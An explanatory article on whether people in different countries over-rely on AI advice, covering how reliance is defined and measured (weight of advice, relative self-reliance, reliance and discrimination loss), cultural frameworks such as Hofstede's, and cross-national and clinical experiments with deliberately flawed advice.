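# Over-reliance on AI advice across countries and cultures

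## What over-reliance on AI advice means, and why countries might differ

Over-reliance on AI advice means following a suggestion from an artificial intelligence system when the suggestion is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Researchers studied this failing in people who supervise autopilots and other automatic machinery long before chatbots existed. People in different societies now consult the same few language models (programs that learn from large collections of text to write and converse), most of which are built by companies in the United States or China. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Researchers want to know whether people in some countries follow AI advice more readily than people in others, and what happens when people in one society act on advice that reflects a different society.

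Suppose an employee in Osaka and an employee in Ohio each ask the same AI assistant to draft a message turning down a manager's request to work on a weekend project. Both get a short, friendly draft that thanks the manager, says no in the second sentence and gives a reason, and both send it unchanged. The Ohio employee might have written roughly the same message anyway. The Osaka employee might have apologized, described the difficulty at some length and left the manager to infer the refusal. This employee may have sent the draft because it was late and a draft was ready, or because they believed the assistant knew how such things are done. A reader can't tell from the message which reason applies, or how either employee will write the next refusal.

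### Reliance, trust and error

In this literature, advice is anything an AI system offers that a person can accept, change or ignore, such as an answer, a forecast, a recommended choice or a draft. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on the advice or keeping the AI's text. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system because one expects it to do well. People can rely on a system without trusting it much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that some people have to use a system they rate poorly. A survey in which one country reports less trust in AI than another therefore doesn't show which of the two relies on it more.

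Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct advice or giving it less weight than its accuracy justifies. People under-rely on AI when they overrate their own ability or have seen the system fail. Researchers comparing countries have to look for both errors, because a population that follows AI advice less often may be making either fewer or more mistakes.

High reliance can be sensible. If a person and an assistant disagree on a hundred yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right on 90 of them, and the person cannot tell the good advice from the bad, the best policy is to follow the assistant every time, which gives 90 right answers. Following it on a random 90 of the hundred would give only 82 on average. If the assistant is right on only 40, perhaps because the questions concern local tax rules that it handles poorly, always following it gives 40 right answers,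 where the person's own judgment would have given 60. The same behaviour is over-reliance only in the second case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this kind of reasoning to define over-reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They take the cases where the person and the AI give different answers and work out how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI. A person over-relies only if they side with it more often than that. Accepting the right amount of advice but the wrong pieces of it is a separate problem, which they call discrimination loss. Many experimenters use a simpler rule and count every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. Under that rule, the person who sensibly followed the 90-per-cent assistant over-relied ten times. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed approach. Ten used the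 simpler rule, ten examined how people whose first answer differed from the AI's responded to correct and incorrect advice, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

The refusal to the manager fits none of these schemes well, because it has no agreed correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that over-reliance is harder to detect in such cases, where people ask for help with personal or creative choices. Researchers who study writing often use the retained-text share, the proportion of the finished text that came from the AI, and several of them call it "AI reliance". It is a fair measure of reliance, but it cannot by itself show *over*-reliance, since people also keep a draft because it is good. Over-reliance concerns single decisions, whereas dependence is a lasting pattern in which someone hands over judgment or practice that they could have exercised themselves.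 Ibrahim and colleagues stress that either can arise without the other.

### Why countries might differ

Countries differ most plainly in how many people use AI. By Microsoft's estimates, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 33.0 per cent in the United States and 24.7 per cent in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Among the countries that the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) picked out in its report on the same figures, it ranged from 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates to 13.4 per cent in Thailand. The estimates are least reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). These are among the places where Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found the strongest uptake of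 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Elsewhere, ordinary users mostly see American products. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together received about four fifths of worldwide visits to generative AI websites by May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, put the American share of visits to major language-model sites at 93 per cent in August 2025, though they also found 11 countries where Chinese models had reached 20 per cent of the market. Chinese models lead in software traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models. They processed 86.74 trillion tokens (small units of text) there in the week of October 5 to 11, 2026, against 18.97 trillion for American models, as Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. By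 the last full week of November, the totals were 165.94 trillion and 13.94 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026), whose figures appear to continue the same series. Token counts are a poor guide to whose advice people read, because one program that sorts documents overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking a question each.

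People who use AI often don't necessarily rely on it more than occasional users, who may copy whatever a chatbot produces while a daily user checks everything. But experience, access and the quality of a model in the local language could all produce national differences in reliance, even without cultural differences.

Culture nonetheless attracts the most attention as an explanation. Researchers who study people and computers most often measure it with the scales of Geert Hofstede, as Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, analysed questionnaires that IBM had given to its staff in dozens of countries around 1970. One of his scales runs from individualism, where people are expected to look after themselves and their immediate family, to collectivism, where lasting groups protect their members in return for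 loyalty. Another, power distance, measures how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept inequality of power. In his original tables, the United States scores 91 for individualism and 40 for power distance, while Japan scores 46 and 54. Japan, the standard example of a collectivist and hierarchical country, is therefore near the middle of both scales.

A chatbot would have to count as an authority for such scores to imply that the employee in Osaka will defer to it more than the employee in Ohio. Someone who takes rank seriously might equally see it as a junior with no standing in the company, and someone who puts the group first might prefer to ask a colleague.

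The American psychologist Michele Gelfand developed a survey measure of cultural tightness, which is the strength of a society's norms and its intolerance of people who break them. In Gelfand's 2011 comparison of 33 nations, Japan was tighter than the United States, Pakistan was among the tightest and Ukraine was among the loosest. Workers in a tight society might avoid AI advice until their employer approves the tool, then follow it closely. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people how important various values were as guiding principles in their own lives. He distinguished ten basic values for individuals, including self-direction, conformity, tradition and benevolence. He used a different set to compare countries, including autonomy versus embeddedness in the group, because values that go together in a person don't always go together in national averages.

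The World Values Survey is more a data source than a theory. Since 1981, its researchers have repeatedly interviewed national samples about religion, family, work and politics, asking concrete questions such as whether divorce is ever justifiable. It is therefore the usual benchmark for comparing a model's answers with what a population reports. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall introduced the distinction between high-context and low-context communication, which bears most directly on the refusal to the manager. High-context speakers rely on shared background and politeness and let the listener work out the point, while low-context speakers state it directly. Hall offered observations but no country scores, so a researcher who calls a country "high-context" may be relying on little more than its reputation.

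The term WEIRD is a warning that most psychology experiments have studied people who are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Research on computer use has the same gap. Ge and colleagues cite a count showing that 28 of the 3,286 papers published in five of the field's leading outlets between 1990 and 2006 focused on culture.

Ge and colleagues use a distinction close to Hofstede's. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings from inner goals, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as bound up with other people and their surroundings, and adjust to both. In the researchers' survey about people's ideal AI, Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling the AI and more about connecting with it. They were also more inclined to want an AI with autonomy, spontaneity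 and emotion. African American respondents resembled both groups. Respondents described their preferences for an imagined future system and were not given advice to accept or reject, so the findings may suggest, but do not show, that people in China would be more open to an AI's influence.

### What a country average cannot tell us about a person

People's scores on these scales usually overlap a great deal between countries. Suppose scores for some value follow bell curves with the same spread in two countries, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, a medium-sized difference by psychologists' standards. If one person is chosen at random from each country, the one from the country with the higher average will score higher about 64 per cent of the time, so a guess based on nationality will be wrong for more than a third of such pairs.

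A relationship between countries need not hold between individuals. The sociologist William Robinson showed this kind of mismatch in 1950 with American census data. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, yet foreign-born individuals were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than natives, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population read well. Similarly, if people in countries with high power distance followed AI advice more, that would not show that deferential individuals do so. People in those countries might have less experience with chatbots or use them in different jobs.

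Ge and colleagues acknowledge that some regions of China are more independent in outlook than others, and that culture also varies with class, profession, age and gender. Engineers in Osaka and Columbus may well have more in common in how they use an AI system than either has with a farmer an hour away. To attribute a difference in reliance to culture, a researcher therefore needs to do more than compare nationalities, by measuring the relevant cultural orientation in each participant and checking whether it accounts for the difference.

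### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and culture often jump from heavy chatbot use to the disappearance of local ways of life. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, list the flattening of cultural practices among the long-term risks of over-reliance and dependence, but they do not test it. Such arguments depend on four empirical claims, and good evidence for one can leave the next unsupported.

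The claim that people rely too much on AI advice is a claim about behaviour. To establish it, a researcher has to know what people would have done alone, what the AI advised, what they finally did and how accurate the advice was. Comparing countries also requires similar participants, tasks and accuracy of advice in each country. Trust surveys and usage statistics do not provide any of this.

A value skew is a systematic difference between the values expressed in a model's answers and those a given population reports. Researchers can test for it without observing users by putting the same questions to the model and to a representative sample of that population, using several wordings and languages to see whether the model's answers hold steady. They also need to check whether the skew appears in the advice people actually request, because a model whose survey answers about obedience resemble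 those of Californians might still write an entirely suitable refusal for someone in Osaka.

Value transmission is a change in the user's own values toward those the AI expresses, and it is the hardest of the four to show in an experiment. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to advice with different slants, measure their values before and after with the AI out of sight, and preferably measure them again some weeks later. The text that people submit cannot substitute for these measurements, because an employee can send a blunt refusal without coming to believe in bluntness.

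A decline in local expression would occur across whole communities and over years. If Japanese and American writers produce more similar texts during one session with an AI assistant, that is homogenization, but they may return to their old habits when they stop using it. To show a decline, researchers would need writing or speech from before and after the tools spread, including some that people produced without AI, and a comparison group with little exposure. They would also have to rule out causes that predate chatbots, such as social media and the spread of English.

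These four things don't have to occur together. Office workers could copy every draft from a model with no value skew. Many people in Osaka could start sending Ohio-style refusals while still finding them slightly rude, so local expression would have declined without any change in their values. And someone who rejects nearly all of an assistant's suggestions might still, after reading them for a year, come to find the outlook they reflect normal.

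## How studies measure over-reliance, and what goes wrong across borders

The easiest way to compare reliance on AI in two countries is to ask people how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who described themselves as more reliant followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-description accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in what people did. Most experimenters therefore measure behaviour instead, and how they do so depends on whether participants estimate a number, pick an answer or write a text.

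### Numerical estimates

The psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described the standard design for estimates in 1995, long before chatbots. It is known as the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. From these three numbers researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

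Suppose a participant thinks a city has 400,000 inhabitants, an AI estimates 600,000, and the participant settles on 450,000. The participant has moved 50,000 of the 200,000 between their first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, choosing the midpoint gives 0.5 and adopting the AI's estimate gives 1.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Someone who starts at 599,000, sees 600,000 and ends at 602,000 gets a weight of 3. Researchers usually set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Schultze and Chen (2025) point out in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* that this can make people look receptive to worthless advice, because it counts their moves away from the advice as zero but keeps their moves towards it.

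National averages also hide differences in how people use advice. In study after study, individual weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. An average of 0.4 could come from people who nearly always adjust modestly toward the advice, or from people who adopt it completely four times in ten and otherwise ignore it. A single piece of very bad advice would do far more damage to the second population.

### Right and wrong answers

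Many AI experiments use questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts every decision in such a task into four cells.

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Wrong adherence (over-reliance) |
| The person overrides it | Wrong overriding (under-reliance) | Correct overriding |

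The simplest rates come straight from the columns:

over-reliance rate = wrong adherence ÷ all cases of wrong advice

under-reliance rate = wrong overriding ÷ all cases of correct advice

How often people follow AI advice is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it seven times. If the person rejects exactly the three errors, all ten final answers are right. If the person follows all three errors and rejects three good recommendations, only four are right.

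The simple over-reliance rate counts cases in which the AI changed nothing, which is a serious problem when comparing countries. Suppose a participant gets wrong advice on 20 yes-or-no questions. On eight of them, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and stayed with it. On the other 12, the participant was right at first, then kept the right answer nine times and gave it up three times. The simple rate counts both the eight shared mistakes and the three changed answers, giving 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent, although the AI misled this person only three times. Even if nobody in two countries ever changed an answer, the country whose people made more of the same mistakes as the AI would have a higher over-reliance rate.

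Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by leaving out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. They use two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

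The participant above kept nine of 12 correct answers, so relative self-reliance is 0.75. If the participant also received correct advice after ten wrong first answers and fixed seven of them, relative AI reliance is 0.7. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI's answer or their own would score 1 on both. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a person who switches to the AI's answer at every disagreement scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

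A study that measures only relative AI reliance can end up recommending explanations that lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case (the 99 per cent confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent). But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent.

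Researchers also still use the four cells. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more, although the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether its sources agreed or not. Because the researchers separated the cells, they could tell that people had become more likely to follow both good and bad advice.

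Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, while ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Even figures with the same name may not be comparable. In their list of formulas, Raees and Papangelis divide the correct answers that people gave up by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. By that formula, the participant above, who gave up three correct answers in 22 disagreements, scores 14 per cent instead of 55. Comparing figures from different countries therefore requires first checking that the denominators match.

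A recorded first answer makes the relative measures possible, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked for one, but it also makes the situation less natural. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many people at work never form a judgment before the AI's suggestion appears, and that people who have written down a first answer may cling to it. If people in one country are more reluctant than others to contradict themselves on the record, this design will make them look more independent than they are at work.

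Experimenters also have to include enough bad advice to see who resists it. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, but picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who correctly guessed that such a tool is usually right would have followed a lot of bad advice. The resulting rates can show that one group resists errors better than another, but they don't estimate how often people follow bad advice in ordinary use.

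### Drafts and suggestions

When people write with an AI, researchers can count the suggestions they take or the text they keep:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

retained-text share = characters in the final text that came from the AI ÷ all characters in the final text

If an assistant offers ten phrases while the employee in Osaka writes to the manager, and the employee accepts four, the acceptance rate is 40 per cent. If 150 of the finished message's 500 characters came from those phrases, the retained-text share is 30 per cent. The two measures can differ sharply. An employee who accepts a complete draft and then rewrites half of it has an acceptance rate of 100 per cent but a retained-text share of about 50 per cent.

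Both measures depend on design choices that seem minor. An assistant that offers suggestions only when the writer pauses will offer more of them to a slow typist. Researchers must decide whether a phrase still counts as the AI's after the writer has softened one word in it. A writer who reads the AI's draft, closes it, and makes the same points in the same order in new words has a retained-text share of zero, even though nearly all the substance came from the draft.

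The larger difficulty is that, as with the refusal to the manager, there is no correct answer, so nobody can say which advice the writer should have rejected. A writer who keeps 80 per cent of the AI's text might be lazy, or might be working in a second language and know that the AI handles it better.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may also lack a single correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for generated text. As a partial substitute, a researcher could plant factual errors in a draft and count how many remain after people edit it, or have people write one message alone and one with the AI, then ask readers to choose between them without knowing which is which. But the readers would have to come from the writer's own community, since a message that pleases readers in Ohio could be the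 wrong one to send in Osaka.

### How much reliance would have been right

When researchers can score the answers, Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker is the clearest standard for measuring over-reliance. Comparing people with this decision-maker also shows how much each kind of mistake worsens their results. The comparison uses a person's reliance level, which is the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

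Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty are about international news, and the AI is right on 54 of them. Forty are about local regulations, and the AI is right on only 10. Always following the AI yields 64 right answers, and never following it yields 36. The baseline is the higher score, 64, because anyone could reach it without looking at individual questions. A rational decision-maker who knows the AI's strengths follows it on the news and ignores it on the regulations, which yields the benchmark score of 54 plus 30, or 84. The difference of 20 is what a person can gain by combining their own answers with the AI's well.

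One participant follows the AI on all the news questions and on a random half of the regulations, 80 times in total. This person can expect 74 right answers. Another follows it 60 times, exactly as often as the rational decision-maker, but on 40 news questions and 20 about regulations, chosen at random within each group. This person can expect only 58, fewer than someone who follows the AI blindly. Guo and colleagues separate the two failures like this:

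reliance loss = (benchmark − best score possible at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score possible at that level − the person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The first participant has a reliance loss of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, and no discrimination loss. The second has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 26 ÷ 20, or 1.3. By this definition the second participant does not over-rely, despite doing much worse.

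Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Comparing how often people in two countries follow advice could therefore miss the difference that most affects the quality of their decisions.

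The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates, where it can overturn the obvious reading of a result. Suppose people in two countries estimate the prices of American houses with the same AI, and both groups give its advice a weight of 0.5. It would be natural to report that they rely on it equally, and they do. But the people in country A know the American market, while those in country B don't. If everyone's errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the best weight of advice is

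best weight = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

where the typical error is the standard deviation of the errors. With errors in thousands of dollars, the two countries compare as follows.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error without advice | 5 | 20 |
| Typical error of the AI | 10 | 10 |
| Weight people give the advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
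| Best weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Typical error after advice | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Typical error at the best weight | 4.5 | 8.9 |

People in countries A and B behave the same way, but those in A over-rely on the advice and those in B under-rely by the same margin. People in A would have been more accurate without the advice, while it nearly halves the error of people in B. By the same arithmetic, people in two countries could give advice very different weights and both be right. Researchers therefore have to measure unaided accuracy separately in each country to compare over-reliance. The formula also assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If people and the AI learned from the same newspapers, the best weight will be different.

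### Unequal difficulty, and an attempt to remove it

In 2012, Hugo Mercier and colleagues compared French and Japanese students in a judge-advisor task. They expected the Japanese students to prefer compromise and so to average their own estimate with the advice more often. The Japanese students did give the advice more weight, but mainly because they more often replaced their own estimate with it. Schultze and Chen think this happened because the questions were harder for the Japanese students. The questions included when the Empire State Building was completed and when Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate than the French students'. People take more advice when a task is hard, and they are right to. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of Japanese culture from that of unfamiliarity with American trivia.

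Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem. A 2023 meta-analysis found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and how much weight its people give to advice, but a modest difference between countries would be easy to miss because the weights vary so much between tasks. Average weights in published German experiments range from below 0.2 to almost 0.8, and in Chinese ones from 0.24 to 0.65.

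Schultze and Chen therefore designed a task that requires only secondary-school mathematics and almost no knowledge of the world. Participants play a meteorologist who must estimate a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements. A fictional colleague then offers an estimate based on a separate set of equally precise measurements, and participants can see how many the colleague had. The best strategy is to average one's own measurements and give the colleague's estimate a weight equal to the colleague's share of all the measurements. If both have three measurements, the best weight is one half, and if the colleague has six and the participant three, it is two thirds.

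In the first test of the task, 83 German students behaved much as people do in other advice experiments. They gave a colleague's estimate an average weight of 0.45 when 0.5 would have been best. When they had no measurements of their own and should have adopted the colleague's estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.89. When the colleague was guessing, they still gave the guess a weight of 0.08.

For the comparison, 149 German and 142 Chinese university students each made 12 estimates on paper. The regions had numbers instead of names, and everybody saw the same measurements and the same advice. Participant and colleague each had either three or six measurements, balanced so that the best weight to give the colleague's advice was 0.5 on average. The Chinese students gave it an average weight of 0.44 and the German students 0.37, so both groups under-relied on it, the Chinese students less so.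 The most common response among German students was to ignore the advice, while among Chinese students it was to settle halfway between their own estimate and the colleague's. The gap between the averages is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

Task difficulty no longer seems to be a confound. The students' first estimates differed from the average of their measurements by about 39 units in China and 38 in Germany, so neither group found the task noticeably harder, and a difference in arithmetic is unlikely to explain the gap.

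A less quoted result favors the German students, who were better at varying their reliance with the quality of the information. When the colleague had six measurements instead of three, the best weight rose by 17 percentage points. German students raised theirs by about nine points and Chinese students by about five. When the students themselves had six measurements instead of three, the best weight fell by 17 points. German students lowered theirs by four, while Chinese students made no detectable adjustment. The Chinese students were still nearer to the right amount of reliance overall, so it is hard to say from this which country takes advice better.

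Schultze and Chen find the gap consistent with collectivism, but they used nationality as a stand-in for culture and acknowledge other explanations. Germany also scores higher than China on Hofstede's scale for uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity, and people who dislike ambiguity might resolve a disagreement by dismissing the other opinion. Chinese students might also have worked harder to please the experimenter. The German students were about five years older on average, and the payments differed too. Students who took part for money received 5 euros in Germany and 7 yuan in China, and the ten most accurate in each country won a bonus of 10 euros or 70 yuan. The bonus was twice the fee in Germany but ten times the fee in China, which may have given the Chinese students more reason to take the advice seriously.

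The advice did not come from an AI either. The researchers told participants that a computer was simulating a colleague who behaved like the average participant. In earlier experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, people gave an algorithm less weight when they knew that it only averaged human judgments. A chatbot that writes confident paragraphs is a very different advisor, and the gap between German and Chinese students might grow, vanish or reverse if a chatbot replaced the simulated colleague. The task is fair to both groups because it leaves out the knowledge that people usually want from a chatbot. Researchers who study AI advice on real topics will have to find questions that are equally hard in each country, or accept unequal ones and calculate a separate benchmark for each country.

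### Other ways for a comparison to fail

Even when the questions are equally hard, participants in two countries rarely take quite the same test. Schultze and Chen wrote their materials in German, then translated them into English and then into Chinese. Little could be lost in translation because the instructions were short and the advice was a number. But a chatbot gives advice in sentences, and a phrase that sounds mildly doubtful in English may sound either firm or evasive in Japanese. A second translator can check the text by translating it back into the original language, but this catches changes of meaning better than changes of tone. If researchers instead let the chatbot answer in each language, its advice may be more accurate in one language than another.

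People in different countries also use rating scales differently. The German and Chinese students showed no detectable difference in how much confidence they gained from the advice, but Schultze and Chen hesitate to conclude that there was none. Earlier research had found that people in many Asian countries, though not in Japan, give more extreme confidence ratings than Westerners, so one point on the scale may not mean the same thing in both countries. Weight of advice is less affected because it is calculated from participants' estimates. But researchers often use ratings of trust or confidence to explain why one group relied more, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings of some kind.

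Fluency is a particularly difficult confound because it affects both how much people should rely on advice and how likely they are to over-rely on it. Someone who takes a test in a second language will misread more questions, which lowers their unaided accuracy and justifies more reliance. They may also miss subtle mistakes in the advice, which makes over-reliance more likely. Researchers who run an experiment in English in India and the United States could mistake either effect for a cultural difference. Testing everyone in their first language brings back the translation problem. Researchers could instead recruit bilingual people in each country and randomly assign the test language, although bilingual people may not be typical of their compatriots.

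That objection applies to most of the available samples. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis relied on crowd workers or other lay participants, with an average of about 309 people per study. Online panels include only people with internet access, and Schultze and Chen warn that access follows income and education more closely in some countries than in others. A panel may come fairly close to a cross-section of the Netherlands but consist largely of young urban graduates in Nigeria. The same dollar fee can also be trivial in one country and a meaningful part of the day's income in another, and people who need to finish many tasks quickly have a reason other than deference to copy the AI. Online participants may also consult a chatbot before they give their supposedly unaided first answer, which would make them seem to agree with the AI from the start.

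Researchers who analyse real conversations avoid some of this artificiality, but they see only people who chose to use AI. Imagine two countries with identical populations. In each, 15 per cent of people are enthusiasts who follow AI advice 60 per cent of the time, and everyone else follows it 30 per cent of the time. In the first country, only the enthusiasts use AI, so users follow 60 per cent of the advice they get. In the second, 75 per cent of people use it, including all the enthusiasts, so users follow 36 per cent on average. The first country looks far more credulous, but the only difference is who has started using AI. Actual adoption rates differ by about this much between the United Arab Emirates and Thailand. Experimenters can avoid the problem by giving advice to a random sample in each country, but many people in that sample would never have asked for it.

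## How far people in different countries follow AI advice

An ideal study of national differences would give comparable people in many countries the same mix of right and wrong AI advice, then report how often people in each country followed the wrong advice. The closest experiment involved 9,000 people in nine countries, but its researchers did not publish separate results for each country. Experiments on moral choices can show that people move towards advice, but not that they rely on it too much. Surveys cover the most countries, but they record what people say about AI, which can differ a good deal from what they do with its advice.

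### Advice that could be right or wrong

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the whole adult population except in China and Russia, where they represented city-dwellers. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications under time pressure. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied which adviser gave the suggestion, whether the suggestion was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

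Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. The advice was right half of the time and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted participants in about half of those rounds. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Switching gained them nothing on average, because the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Their mistake was reasonable, though, because the researchers had just told them that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training.

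Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied whether automation bias, the usual term for over-reliance on automatic systems, depends on what people know about AI. They measured familiarity (whether participants had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, or having used an application they recognised as AI), and combined the three in an index. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of changing an answer was highest somewhere in the middle of each scale.

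| | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The researchers think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that people who know a lot are more balanced. The right-hand column is the least reliable. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right, and the 16 per cent for the combined index seems to be for a score of 1, which nobody reached. The top score in the researchers' summary statistics is 0.86, for which their published coefficients give about 19 per cent, almost the same as the figure for people who know nothing about AI.

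Some changes of answer correct mistakes, so more switching does not necessarily mean more over-reliance. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that fixed an error rather than introducing one rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Knowing more about AI may have helped these participants choose which advice to take. Guo and colleagues would count this as a smaller discrimination loss.

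Horowitz and Kahn gave each country its own baseline, so all the estimates in the table compare participants with their own compatriots. This is a sensible way to find out whether familiarity matters within countries, but it leaves out the differences between them. The data could still be used to measure those differences, since they include nearly 40,000 rounds with AI advice, or about 4,400 per country. In roughly a quarter of these, a participant who was right at first would have received wrong advice. A thousand or so such cases per country would be enough to calculate relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice. However, the paper appeared in June 2023, so few participants can have had much practice with chatbots. The results would describe adults who had barely heard of AI, and there are few such adults now.

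Single-country trials are more recent, and some test professionals on their own work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as they saw fit. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

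Examiners scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing their group. Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed group. About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so these averages include physicians who never saw its recommendations.

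The errors affected only three cases, so they did more damage in those cases than the averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who received a flawed recommendation chose the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for those who received a good one. Over-reliance explains only part of that gap. Some physicians would have missed the diagnosis on their own, and a correct recommendation would have helped them, while a wrong one would have made no difference. Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, its results don't separate the benefit of correct recommendations from the harm of wrong ones.

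Doctors outside Pakistan also follow bad suggestions, so deference may not explain these results, although Pakistan was among the tightest societies in Gelfand's comparison. A German team led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These drops are much larger than the one in Pakistan, but the tasks are too different to support a comparison between Germans and Pakistanis. For example, the radiologists had to look at every suggestion, while the physicians in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT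 altogether.

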